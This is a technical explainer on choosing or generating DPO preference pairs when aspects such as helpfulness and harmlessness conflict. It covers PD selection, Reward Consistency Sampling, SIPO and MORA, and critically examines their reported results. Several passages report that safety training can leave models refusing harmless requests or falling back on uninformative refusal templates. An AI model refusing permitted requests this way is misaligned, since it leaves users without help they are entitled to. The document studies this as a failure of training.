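$$\mathrm{PD} = -\sum_{k'\neq k}\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{g_{k'}}{q_{k'}},\,-1,\,1\Big)$$

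Suppose the quantiles in the full dataset are 2 for instruction following, 2 for truthfulness, 1 for honesty and 4 for helpfulness. On pair 1, the length penalty is 0.1, so the gaps become 1.2, 0.6 and 2.0. Dividing by the quantiles gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and the PD is −1.7. The same calculation for all five pairs gives:

| Pair | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | PD | Kept at a 40% budget |
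|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.7 | yes |
| 2 | – | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.8 | no |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – | 0.4 | −1.4 | yes |
| 4 | −0.2 | – | −0.2 | 1 (clipped from 1.5) | −0.6 | no |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 | – | +1.8 | no |

Both corrections change which pairs the developer selects. If the developer forgot to subtract the length penalty, pair 2 would have a PD of −2.2 and replace pair 3. If the developer subtracted the penalty but didn't scale the gaps before adding them, pair 4 would come first because of its one extreme helpfulness score, even though the other two proxies slightly favour the loser.

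Scaling gives a nearly random proxy as much influence as an accurate one. A proxy that has learned little tends to give small gaps, which limits its influence on a plain sum, but dividing by the quantile stretches those gaps to the same range as the other proxies'. It therefore makes sense to leave out any proxy whose accuracy on held-out pairs is close to 50%.

Step 6 ranks all the pairs in a single list, whatever their aspect. Pair 5 drops out with its label unchanged, because the method never swaps winner and loser. In step 7, DPO treats the remaining pairs alike, without using PD again. Zhang and colleagues processed the pairs in batches of 32 with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, so training on 30% of UltraFeedback took about 600 steps, compared with about 2,000 for the full data.

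### How much the settings matter

Zhang and colleagues varied the length penalty and the quantile separately, and measured plain win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For the UltraFeedback tests they used Qwen2.5-7B, whose win rate was 4.36% before preference training and 9.33% after DPO on all the pairs. They also tested the penalty on HelpSteer, where training on all the pairs gave a win rate of 5.55%.

| Length penalty $\rho$ | UltraFeedback, win rate (%) | HelpSteer, win rate (%) |
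|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.70 | 6.91 |
| 0.0001 | 13.07 | 7.67 |
| 0.0005 | 13.23 | 7.64 |
| 0.001 | 13.81 | 7.55 |
| 0.003 | 13.41 | 7.56 |
| 0.005 | 13.15 | 7.37 |
| 0.01 | 12.77 | 7.59 |
| 0.1 | 11.85 | 7.43 |

Every penalty setting did better than training on all the pairs, so the method doesn't depend on finding an exact value. A penalty of 0.001 did best on UltraFeedback, while all the non-zero penalties gave similar results on HelpSteer.

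The win rate was 12.76% with a quantile of 1, 13.94% at 0.99, 13.81% at 0.98, 13.55% at 0.95, 12.83% at 0.90 and 12.44% at 0.85. A quantile of 1 divides by the largest gap in the dataset and clips nothing, so it doesn't protect against outliers. If one helpfulness gap in the invented dataset were 40, the other helpfulness gaps would shrink to a tenth of their values in the table and helpfulness would hardly count. A quantile of 0.85 clips 15% of the gaps, which erases the differences between those gaps.

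These differences are small for this benchmark. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 13% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, or somewhat less when comparing two models on the same prompts. The results support some length penalty and some clipping, but they don't show whether 0.98 or 0.99 is better. They probably come from a 40% budget, since the win score reported with the 13.81% matches the one for 40%.

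The budget has a larger effect. The next table gives average win scores on five sets of test prompts. A score of 1 means the model does as well as one trained on overall labels for all the pairs, and 2 means it wins every comparison. "Proxies" is the method described above, while "ratings" computes PD from the ratings already in the dataset. The Llama results on UltraFeedback are for the training set with 10% conflict.

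| Model and data | Source of PD | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | proxies | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| | ratings | 1.17 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.21 |
| Llama, HelpSteer | proxies | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| | ratings | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | proxies | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| | ratings | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer | proxies | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
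| | ratings | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.21 |

With proxies, the score levels off at 30% only for the Llama model on UltraFeedback. In the other three cases it is still rising at 50%, so 30% isn't the best budget in general. The number of pairs may matter as much as the percentage. Half of HelpSteer is about 9,000 pairs, fewer than the 12,700 in a fifth of UltraFeedback. For a small dataset, a larger share is probably a better starting point.

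Win scores can be misleading when choosing a budget, because the judge in these comparisons tends to score longer responses higher. For the Llama model on UltraFeedback, selection without length correction reached win scores of 1.26 at a 40% budget and 1.27 at 50%, ahead of the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues report that the corrected version stayed ahead on the length-controlled win rate, and that measure is safer for comparing budgets.

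### Three sources for the scores

If every response already has a rating on every aspect, the developer can skip steps 2 and 3 and compute PD by subtracting ratings, without using proxies for the missing gaps. In the table above, ratings do about as well as proxies in two of the four cases and worse in the other two, even though the proxies are meant to predict those ratings. The difference is largest for Qwen on UltraFeedback, where proxies gave a length-controlled win rate of 22.17% and ratings gave 17.03%.

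Coarse ratings may be part of the reason. When ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, the PD from three other aspects is also a whole number, so thousands of pairs can share the same score. The cut-off will usually fall inside such a group, and the developer then needs another way to choose among the tied pairs. Proxies give finer scores. They also learn from many examples what a judge usually prefers, which smooths out errors in single ratings but can also smooth out justified exceptions. Ratings also have no length correction unless the developer adds one.

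A strong language model could also score every pair on every aspect. Zhang and colleagues propose this as future work but note the high cost and the reliance on an outside model. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 in a similar way for *2D-DPO*. The UltraFeedback pairs would need about 381,000 requests, one for each missing aspect score of each response. Scoring on a finer scale than 1 to 5 would reduce ties, but the model might still favour long answers.

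Proxies are the natural choice when a large dataset has one label per pair and the prompts are similar across aspects. Existing ratings cost nothing extra and are a reasonable starting point. A strong model makes most sense for small datasets, or for subjects too specialised for a small proxy to learn from a few thousand examples. A developer can also check the proxies against a strong model's scores on a few hundred pairs.

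### Signs that the selection has gone wrong

A selected subset can look reasonable in a random sample and still be skewed as a whole. Six checks are quick enough to run before DPO. Zhang and colleagues report the first three in some form, and the others follow from how the method works.

| Check | Warning sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of winners minus losers, in kept pairs and in all pairs | kept winners are much longer | reported |
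| Proxy predictions against true labels on other aspects' pairs | accuracy close to 50% | reported |
| Distribution of PD | the cut-off is close to 0 | distribution reported, cut-off check inferred |
| Kept pairs per aspect | one aspect has nearly vanished | inferred |
| Share of kept pairs that also trained a shared proxy | far above the sampling rate of 30% | inferred |
| Proxy accuracy on each kind of prompt | much lower on unfamiliar material | inferred; risk acknowledged |

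For the length check, Zhang and colleagues plotted the length differences in the subsets they selected with and without correction. The uncorrected method strongly favoured pairs in which the winner was much longer, and the corrected method favoured them less. Some difference is normal, because a better answer often needs to be longer. If the skew is large, the developer can increase $\rho$, or group the pairs by length difference and select from each group separately.

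UltraFeedback has ratings for every aspect, including those hidden from the selection method, which made it possible to check the proxies well. Their error rate was low and hardly changed with the level of conflict in the dataset. In newly collected data, each pair has only one label, so the developer has to buy a few hundred extra labels to run the same test. Testing each proxy only on held-out pairs from its own set would miss errors that appear when it scores pairs from the other sets.

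The PD scores in their experiments clustered around zero, with a small group that was strongly negative. As the budget grows, selection runs out of strongly negative pairs and reaches the many pairs near zero, where a small error in a proxy decides whether a pair stays. If the cut-off is close to zero, retraining the proxies with another random seed will show how much of the subset depends on chance. A large change in the selected pairs is a reason to lower the budget or improve the proxies.

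An aspect that often disagrees with the others can lose most of its pairs in step 6. If honesty supplied 25% of the dataset but only 3% of the subset, the trained model would learn little from honesty labels. Counting the kept pairs by aspect would reveal this and takes one line of code, but Zhang and colleagues don't report these counts. A separate budget for each aspect prevents the loss, but keeps some pairs with a higher PD.

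Unfamiliar material can cause a similar loss. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that proxies may fail on data unlike their training data. If the proxies can't score legal answers reliably, for example, their gaps on those pairs may be small or point in different directions. PD then stays near zero, and legal questions drop out of the subset even if their labels are excellent. The proxies may instead all favor longer answers, which fills the subset with legal answers that won mainly because of their length. The developer should compare the mix of topics before and after selection, and label a sample from any topic whose share changes sharply.

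## Choosing or writing pairs on which every aspect agrees

PD selection can only choose among pairs already in a dataset. If every pair on some topic is in conflict, the developer has to keep some of those pairs or lose the topic. Two other methods make new pairs. Reward Consistency Sampling draws new responses from a model and pairs those whose ranking is the same on every aspect. SIPO, short for self-improvement DPO towards Pareto optimality, has the model write a response meant to beat both original responses on every aspect.

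### The reward consistency criterion

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, call a pair reward-consistent if the winner scores higher on every aspect:

$$r_k(x,y_w) > r_k(x,y_l)\quad\text{for every aspect } k$$

A pair on which every aspect agrees has no inter-aspect conflict and no ties. This criterion doesn't use an overall reward, so the developer doesn't have to decide how much each aspect counts.

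Xu and colleagues argue from gradients that a pair reduces conflict if and only if every aspect agrees with its label. They reason that all aspects share one gradient direction on a pair, so a small training step towards the recorded winner lowers the loss for aspects that agree with the label and raises it for those that don't. The step therefore helps every aspect only if they all agree.

This holds for one small step, measured on the pair just trained on, and it assumes that the reward models rank the two responses correctly. It doesn't cover the effect on other prompts. Suppose a user asks how to make a neighbour's dog ill because it barks all night. One response is a bare refusal, and the other is an angry rant that encourages cruelty and contains no usable advice. The refusal is better on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the pair is consistent. But training on many such pairs can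 make the model less helpful by teaching it to refuse harmless requests too, such as how to stop a dog from barking.

### Sampling consistent pairs

In Reward Consistency Sampling, a model generates several responses to each prompt. Reward models score each response on every aspect, and the method forms pairs in which one response scores higher than the other on all aspects. It relaxes this criterion when few pairs qualify.

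Sampling helps because the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Eight responses form 28 pairs, while a typical preference dataset offers one pair per prompt. If the scores on two aspects follow a normal distribution, the expected number of consistent pairs depends on their correlation:

| Correlation between the two aspects | Share of pairs that agree | Expected number among 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|
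| 0 | 50% | 14 |
| −0.5 | 33% | 9.3 |
| −0.8 | 20% | 5.7 |
| −0.95 | 10% | 2.8 |
| −1 | 0% | 0 |

Eight responses form 28 pairs, and all aspects usually agree on some of them, even when the trade-off is strong. Adding aspects also reduces the number of agreeing pairs, to an average of 3.5 with four uncorrelated aspects. When the trade-off is strong, the agreeing pairs tend to have small score gaps, so a small scoring error is more likely to reverse one of those gaps.

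The mildest way to relax the criterion is to accept ties. A looser rule accepts a small loss on some aspects, for instance any gap above −0.1. The harm is proportional to the size of the gap. Moving one percentage point of probability from the loser to the winner changes the average reward on an aspect by 0.01 times its gap, so a gap of −0.1 lowers the reward by a twentieth as much as a gap of −2. However, the DPO loss uses only the label, so the strength of the training signal doesn't depend on the gap.

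Xu and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.37% in harmless rate and helpfulness win rate when they train for both aspects. The average can rise even if one measure falls. If the harmless rate rose by 30 points and the helpfulness win rate fell by 4, the average gain would still be 13 points. Training on sampled responses also replaces the dataset's text with the model's own, so a comparison with the original data doesn't isolate the effect of agreement. A control run on sampled pairs chosen without requiring the aspects to agree would isolate it.

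A separate experiment, in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), gives results for each aspect. Huang, Lin and colleagues sampled 16, 32 or 64 responses per prompt and used a safety classifier to label each one safe or unsafe. The winner was the safe response with the highest reward-model score, and the loser was the unsafe response with the lowest. If no response was unsafe, the lowest-scoring safe one became the loser, so the method accepted a tie on safety. With the reward-model score as the second aspect, nearly all these pairs should meet the criterion or its mildest relaxation.

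They trained a Llama 3 model on prompts from SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. The helpfulness win rate of the starting model is 50% by definition.

| Training | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Safety only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0 | 68.3 |
| Sampled pairs, simultaneous, 16 responses | 99.5 | 54.4 |
| Sampled pairs, simultaneous, 64 responses | 99.4 | 54.3 |
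| Sampled pairs, sequential, 16 responses | 99.8 | 39.6 |
| Sampled pairs, sequential, 64 responses | 97.5 | 46.4 |

Simultaneous training improved both aspects, which neither single-aspect run did. Sequential training made the model less helpful than at the start, even though it used the same rule for forming pairs. Agreement on each pair therefore doesn't guarantee that every aspect improves overall. Huang and colleagues observe that models often fall back on uninformative refusal templates during safety training, which would explain the loss of helpfulness. The sequential results are also unstable. The win rate was only 34.4% with 32 responses, so the difference between using 16 and 64 responses may be noise.

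### SIPO: writing a better third response

Filtering discards most of the data when most pairs conflict, as in BeaverTails. In HelpSteer, Li and colleagues found conflicts in only 12% of pairs with three aspects and 18% with five. Their alternative to filtering, SIPO, keeps the prompts but replaces the comparison between the two original responses with two new comparisons.

SIPO first trains one full-size model per aspect, using ordinary DPO on that aspect's labels. It then samples responses with MOD, an existing decoding method that runs the models together and mixes their next-token predictions in chosen proportions. Li and colleagues used six proportions, from only the helpfulness model to only the harmlessness model, to get varied responses to each prompt.

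In the refinement stage, a model reviews each response and suggests three ways to improve it on both aspects. The models that wrote the response then rewrite it with those suggestions in the prompt. Li and colleagues had planned to mix the aspects for the reviews too, but dropped the plan because different models wrote very similar reviews. They used only the harmlessness model for BeaverTails and the correctness model for HelpSteer.

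The rewriting can be modest. In one of their examples, the question is what the United States should do to prevent people on welfare from having children. The original answer proposes family support, financial incentives to delay childbearing, and reproductive health education. The reviewer suggests that it avoid implying restrictions on reproductive choice. The rewritten answer opens with a sentence about people's right to make their own choices and repeats the rest almost word for word, including the incentives and the stated aim of preventing these births.

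The filtering stage compares the refined and unrefined responses with the two originals, using scores from six models. Two of the models each cover one aspect, and the other four have parameters that are weighted averages of those two models' parameters. A new response must score higher than both originals under all six models. If several do, the one with the highest average score is kept.

The printed formula for these scores is worth checking before use. It scores aspect $i$ with $\beta\log\pi_{\theta_i}(y \mid x)$, omitting the reference model's probability, which DPO divides by. Without that division, a response scores well just for being short or typical of the model's own writing. If tokens average a log-probability of −0.7, a 200-token response has a total log-probability of −140 and a 100-token response has −70, so the shorter one scores higher whatever their quality. The mistake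 may be only in the printed formula, because the new HelpSteer responses were more verbose than the originals, which a filter favoring short responses would make less likely.

A new response passed the filter for 2,102 of 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails pairs (84%) and 369 of 582 conflicting HelpSteer pairs (63%). Li and colleagues had only 970 HelpSteer training pairs after removing long texts and ties, and 582 is exactly 60% of that. If all 582 came from the training pairs, conflict was far more common in that set than the 12% to 18% they report for the dataset, and the gain on ordinary HelpSteer data would probably be smaller.

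The last stage trains each aspect's model again, on pairs that match the new response $y_c$ against each of the original responses, $a$ and $b$. Every aspect's label prefers $y_c$ in both pairs. An additional loss term raises the probability of $y_c$ directly, because DPO alone can let the probabilities of both responses in a pair fall.

### What SIPO achieved

Li and colleagues tested SIPO mainly on a 7B Llama 2 model, with 500 test questions for BeaverTails and 188 for HelpSteer. Public reward models scored the answers. SIPO's Pareto front was well ahead of those of MODPO, DPO soup, a weighted sum of DPO losses, and MOD without further training. On BeaverTails, Li and colleagues report average gains of 2.1 reward-model points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness. Compared with MOD alone, the strongest baseline, the BeaverTails gain was mostly in helpfulness. The reported averages probably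 include comparisons with weaker baselines as well.

The new responses themselves are less impressive when outside reward models score them. For each aspect, the table compares their average score with that of the better of the two kinds of original response.

| Dataset | Aspect | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | helpfulness | −11.75% |
| BeaverTails | harmlessness | +96.83% |
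| HelpSteer | correctness | +6.03% |
| HelpSteer | verbosity | +27.44% |

On BeaverTails, the new responses were on average less helpful than the originals that had won on helpfulness, so many of them can't have been better on every aspect, as they were meant to be. The trained model still became more helpful, possibly because the new responses were more helpful than the refusals and other safe originals, so half of the new pairs still favored helpfulness. On HelpSteer, the larger gain was in verbosity, which measures length and detail. A developer who wants concise answers would consider that a drawback.

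In ablations, replacing the filter with a random sample of the rewritten responses hurt more than removing the rewriting stage, and on HelpSteer it left some models worse than MOD alone. Of the pairs tried for retraining, the original winner and loser gave the worst results. Using only pairs that prefer $y_c$ to the original winner worked about as well as SIPO on BeaverTails but less well on HelpSteer, perhaps because the model no longer ranked the original loser as worse.

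Li and colleagues also ran SIPO on pairs that had no conflict. It brought no improvement and sometimes did worse than MOD alone. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come simply from adding more of the model's own text. But the original winner of an agreed pair is already good on both aspects, so a new response has less room to improve on it.

Alpaca-7B's context was too short for the rewriting stage, but a reduced version of SIPO still beat every baseline on BeaverTails with that model. All the experiments used two aspects, 7B models and a single round of generation.

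### One refusal, one harmful answer and a third response

The request to make the neighbour's dog ill shows what each method does with a conflict. The scores below are invented.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: says only that it can't help | −1 | 2 |
| Harmful answer: explains how to make the dog ill | 1 | −3 |
| Third response: declines to hurt the dog, explains why, and describes how to log the noise, approach the neighbour and file a complaint | 2 | 3 |

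The three responses form three pairs:

| Winner | Loser | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Reward-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refusal | harmful answer | −2 | +5 | no |
| third response | refusal | +3 | +1 | yes |
| third response | harmful answer | +1 | +6 | yes |

If the dataset has only the first pair, with a harmlessness label, that pair's PD is +2. PD selection would drop it, so the model would learn nothing from this prompt. Reward Consistency Sampling could use either of the other pairs if the third response appeared among the samples. SIPO would try to write that response and then train on both pairs.

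Neither new pair compares the refusal with the harmful answer. SIPO's harmlessness model learned to prefer the refusal from the original labels, but a model trained only on new pairs has not. If that model fails to find a constructive alternative for some other dangerous request, it won't have learned from these two pairs to refuse. A developer who gives harmlessness priority may therefore want to keep the first pair too.

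The result also depends on how the judges define the aspects. A helpfulness judge who rewards literal compliance might give the third response 0, below the harmful answer's 1, so the last pair would fail the criterion. A binary safety classifier would mark both the refusal and the third response as safe, so they would tie on harmlessness and the second pair would pass only under a relaxed rule.

### Strict agreement or a graded sum

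Reward consistency depends only on the sign of each gap, while PD adds up the sizes of the gaps, so the two rules can rank the same pairs in opposite order. In this table, the label comes from the first aspect.

| Gaps on four aspects | Reward-consistent | PD |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, −0.1 | no | −1.9 |
| +0.05, +0.05, +0.05, +0.05 | yes | −0.15 |

PD makes better use of the first pair if the gap of −0.1 is noise. If the gap is in harmlessness and reflects one dangerous sentence in a long answer, the strict rule is safer. Strict agreement also avoids having to put different reward models on a common scale, because rescaling a gap never changes its sign. However, each additional aspect adds another chance for a sign error.

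Suppose four reward models, one per aspect, are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and a pair is kept only if all four score the same response higher. A pair on which all four aspects truly agree is kept 41% of the time. A pair with one dissenting aspect is kept if only that aspect's model is wrong, which happens 10% of the time. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, about 80% of the kept pairs are truly consistent. Requiring a minimum score gap on each aspect would reduce the errors but leave even fewer pairs.

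Generating many responses and taking the best adds another source of error. A response can rank first because it is good or because the scoring models overrate it, and a larger pool contains more overrated responses. PD selection has this problem too, since it picks the most extreme pairs, but it doesn't generate new responses that the scorer might overrate. The lower helpfulness of SIPO's BeaverTails responses under outside reward models is consistent with this explanation. SIPO also scores responses with the same models that wrote them, so the scorers may miss flaws that those models tend to produce. Filtering with an independent reward model would be a better test.

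SIPO needs far more computation than PD selection. With one response per proportion, it generates six responses, six reviews and six rewrites for each prompt, or 45,000 texts for 2,500 prompts. Scoring 12 candidates and two originals per prompt with six models adds 210,000 scores. PD selection for the same two-aspect pairs needs 5,000 scores and no new text. Its scores come from small proxies, while SIPO needs a full-size model for each aspect. The proxies take time to train, but scoring a text is much faster than generating it because the model can process all its tokens at once.

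| | PD selection | Reward Consistency Sampling | SIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | existing | sampled | one new response against two originals |
| Rule | lowest sum of opposing gaps | winner ahead on every aspect | new response ahead of both originals on every score |
| Main cost | small proxy models | sampling and scoring | several rounds of generation, and a model per aspect |
| Prompts where it fails | dropped if conflict is high | no pair, or a relaxed one | no new pair |

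In all of SIPO's new pairs, the winner is the model's own text and the loser comes from the dataset, so the model could lower its loss partly by favouring its own style over the dataset's, without learning anything about helpfulness or harmlessness. Pairs in which both responses come from the same model avoid this problem.

When the conflicts are mostly labelling errors, as Zhang and colleagues assume, PD selection takes less work and there is little reason to write new responses. New responses are more useful when the conflicts are real trade-offs on prompts that the developer needs to keep. A developer could also use both, applying PD selection to the existing pairs and generating new responses only for important prompts that selection removes.

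### When no response satisfies every aspect

Both generating methods work only if a response good on all aspects exists and the model can find it. SIPO failed to find one for 16% of the BeaverTails pairs and 37% of the HelpSteer pairs. More samples or a stronger model might eliminate some of these failures. Li and colleagues suggest having a stronger model write the responses, but they did not test this.

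For other prompts, this is impossible because the aspects conflict. If one aspect rewards brevity and another rewards complete coverage, a response that is already as short as its content allows can't be improved on both. A safe response to a purely harmful request, such as how to poison a dog, can't score well on helpfulness if the judge defines helpfulness as fulfilling the request.

Huang and colleagues argue that this limit comes from the prompt. On pure safety prompts, over 30% of their model's responses received the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 responses instead of 16 didn't improve the distribution of scores. This is expected if the distribution covers all the samples, because drawing more responses from the same model doesn't change their average quality. The score of the best response to each prompt would be more informative. The training results are stronger evidence.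 In simultaneous training, pairs drawn from 64 responses gave no higher helpfulness than pairs drawn from 16.

Their remedy, MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation), rewrites the prompt. It finds prompts with a low average helpfulness reward and has a language model merge each one with a second request that has a complementary purpose. The target model then answers several versions of the merged prompt. Among the versions whose answers can meet the requirements on all aspects, MORA selects the one with the largest reward gap between its best acceptable answer and its worst unacceptable answer. Those two answers become the pair. The dog question might become a request for ways to make the dog ill and ways to sleep through the noise, so that a response can decline the first part and answer the second.

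Huang and colleagues report that simultaneous training improved overall reward by an average of 4.6%. In sequential training, single aspects improved by 5% to 12.4%, with harmless rates above 97%. But the merged prompt differs from the original, purely harmful request. Training on the merged prompt may teach the model to separate acceptable from unacceptable parts of a request, but the original request still has no response that is preferred on both aspects.

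For such requests, the developer has to decide which aspect comes first. One way is to require safety and compare helpfulness only among safe responses, which is close to how Huang and colleagues chose their winners. A brief refusal then beats a detailed harmful answer, and a refusal that offers a useful alternative beats the brief one. The strict criterion excludes the first of these pairs because the aspects disagree on it. If it excludes most of the purely harmful prompts this way, the new dataset will contain few examples of when to refuse, so it makes sense to count the lost prompts by topic before training.

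## Does the subset match the full data?

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, a model trained on the pairs with the lowest PD did better than one trained on all the pairs. This held for two models and two datasets, and the gain was larger when the data contained more conflict. But all the results are overall scores, so they don't show whether the subset-trained model matched the other on each aspect.

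### How the comparison worked

The experiments simulate the situation of a developer who has only one label per pair. Zhang and colleagues used the 63,452 UltraFeedback pairs and 18,010 HelpSteer pairs described earlier. Each pair consists of the best-rated response and a random one, and its label comes from one randomly drawn aspect.

They first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions, so the "starting model" below already answers questions but has had no preference training. They compared PD selection with DPO on all the pairs, DFPO on all the pairs, and DPO on a random subset of the same size. Other baselines used the full data relabelled with overall or mean ratings, or pairs selected with a single reward model.

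Two language models acted as judges. GPT-4o judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2. For the win score, Qwen2-Max compared answers to 1,030 instructions from five public test sets with those of a model trained on overall labels. It judged each pair of answers twice, in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The win score is

$$\text{win score} = 1 + \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

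A score of 1.24 therefore means that wins exceeded losses by 24% of the prompts.

### Results on the two public datasets

These are the results for Llama on UltraFeedback:

| Training | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Win score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.08 | 14.00 | 0.64 | – |
| DPO, all pairs | 15.18 | 21.14 | 1.08 | 33.6 |
| DFPO, all pairs | 19.42 | 24.73 | 1.25 | 42.1 |
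| DPO, random 30% | 14.72 | 19.56 | 1.02 | 10.1 |
| DPO, 30% with the lowest PD | 21.00 | 26.11 | 1.24 | 18.6 |

Training on the PD-selected subset beat training on the full data by about 5 points on the length-controlled win rate, and beat the random subset by 6.5. It also beat DFPO on all the pairs by 1.4 points on that measure and matched it on the win score. The PD information therefore seems to help whether it is used in the loss or to select pairs, but selection took less than half the computing time.

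PD selection and the full data ranked in the same order for the other three combinations of model and dataset. The figures are length-controlled win rates in percent.

| Model and data | Budget | Starting model | All pairs, DPO | All pairs, DFPO | Random subset | Lowest PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer | 50% | 8.25 | 9.97 | 10.35 | 8.50 | 12.13 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 30% stated, probably 40% | 9.12 | 15.60 | 18.42 | 16.03 | 22.17 |
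| Qwen, HelpSteer | 50% | 9.12 | 10.63 | 12.26 | 10.69 | 12.98 |

The budget for Qwen on UltraFeedback is uncertain because the win scores reported with these results match the detailed results for a 40% budget. The Llama starting model differs between the two datasets, with a win rate of 14.00% in one table and 8.25% in the other, so the Llama results on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer aren't directly comparable.

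For Qwen, the random subset did as well as the full data on both datasets, so matching the full data is weak evidence that a selection method works. The selected subset's advantage over a random subset is better evidence, and it ranged from 2.3 to 6.5 points across the four combinations.

The HelpSteer gains are less certain than the UltraFeedback gains. On UltraFeedback, Llama's plain win rate was 5.8 points higher with the subset than with the full data, about three times the standard error for 805 prompts. On HelpSteer it was 2.0 points higher, about 1.6 standard errors. Qwen's gains were 2.8 standard errors on UltraFeedback and 1.7 on HelpSteer. These calculations treat the results of the subset-trained and full-data models as independent, which overstates the error if both models do poorly on the same prompts.

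The win scores give some reassurance. In all four combinations, the selected subset scored higher than the full data on each of the five test sets. Even a budget of 20% gave an average win score at least equal to that of the full data:

| Model and data | Lowest PD, 20% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| Llama, HelpSteer | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 1.26 | 1.15 |
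| Qwen, HelpSteer | 1.03 | 1.03 |

None of this measures variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues report a spread beside each win score, but it matches the variation among the five test sets, and they give only one result for each setting.

### Less data doesn't save as much computing time

For Llama on UltraFeedback, PD selection cut the number of pairs by 70% but the computing time by only 45%, from 33.6 to 18.6 GPU-hours. Training the proxies and scoring the pairs took about 8.5 of the 18.6 hours. On HelpSteer, using half the pairs cut the time by 13%, from 10.0 to 8.7 GPU-hours.

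If training time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, selection saves time only when the budget is below about 75% on UltraFeedback or about 63% on HelpSteer. But the developer has to score the pairs only once. Training a second model on the same UltraFeedback subset would take another 10.1 hours, for a total of 28.7 GPU-hours, compared with 67.2 for training both models on all the pairs. If the dataset already has ratings on every aspect, even the first run takes only 10.1 hours. Llama's length-controlled win rate was 25.38% with ratings, close to the 26.11% with proxies.

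Other selection methods have the same overhead. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs by how clearly a DPO-trained model separates the winner from the loser. Using 10% of the Skywork dataset reduced the total time by 34%, from 126 minutes for training on all of it to 83 minutes for scoring, selection and training.

### More conflict in the data

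To test the effect of conflict, Zhang and colleagues compared their three UltraFeedback training sets, which have 10% (the main set), 20% and 30% conflicting labels. They varied this share by drawing some aspects more often than others when they assigned the labels.

| Training | Win score at 10% conflict | At 20% | At 30% | Length-controlled win rate at 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 21.14 | 16.44 |
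| DFPO, all pairs | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.09 | 24.73 | 20.99 |
| DPO, random 30% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 19.56 | 18.82 |
| DPO, 30% with the lowest PD | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.21 | 26.11 | 24.71 |

The score of 0.96 for all pairs at 30% conflict may be too high. The detailed results give 0.91, which fits the scores on the five separate test sets.

As conflict rose from 10% to 30%, the length-controlled win rate fell by 4.7 points with DPO and 3.7 with DFPO when each was trained on all the pairs, but by only 1.4 with PD selection. The drop with DFPO fits its loss function, which still trains on the disputed pairs.

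The random subset lost only 0.7 points, although it should contain the same share of conflicting labels as the full data. At 30% conflict it did better than the full data, and a random half of the pairs did better still, with a win score of 1.06. Conflicting labels may therefore harm the model mostly late in training. The model could learn the preferences that most labels share in the first few hundred steps, then start fitting the contradictory labels one by one. If so, part of the subset's advantage over the full data comes from stopping earlier, regardless of which pairs it contains. Chance variation between runs could also produce this pattern.

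The test conditions also favour PD selection. The three versions differ in the share of conflicting labels that come from one particular aspect. When conflict is concentrated in one aspect, the labels for the other three remain mostly consistent, so their proxies can outweigh it. Conflict spread across all four aspects would make the proxies less reliable. Even at the 30% level, 70% of the labels agree with the overall preference, so a 30% budget leaves plenty of good pairs to choose from.

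### Training on the most disputed pairs

As a control, Zhang and colleagues reversed the rule and trained Llama on the pairs with the highest PD. They also tried pairs from the middle of the ranking. These are the win scores on UltraFeedback at 10% conflict, where the starting model scored 0.64 and DPO on all the pairs scored 1.08:

| Budget | Highest PD | Middle PD | Random | Lowest PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
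| 20% | 0.54 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.22 |

Training on the most disputed 20% of pairs made the model worse. Training on the most disputed 30% left it about the same, and larger budgets improved it, presumably because they included more pairs with correct labels. In the version with 30% conflict, reversed selection left the model worse than it started at budgets up to 40%.

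Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high-PD pairs are harmful and that developers should discard them. The result shows that PD identifies pairs whose labels favor the worse response, at least by the judge's standards. But it is weaker evidence of how much harm these pairs do in a normal dataset, where many other pairs counteract them. It also doesn't show that the responses are useless, since the same pairs might be good training data with the winner and loser swapped.

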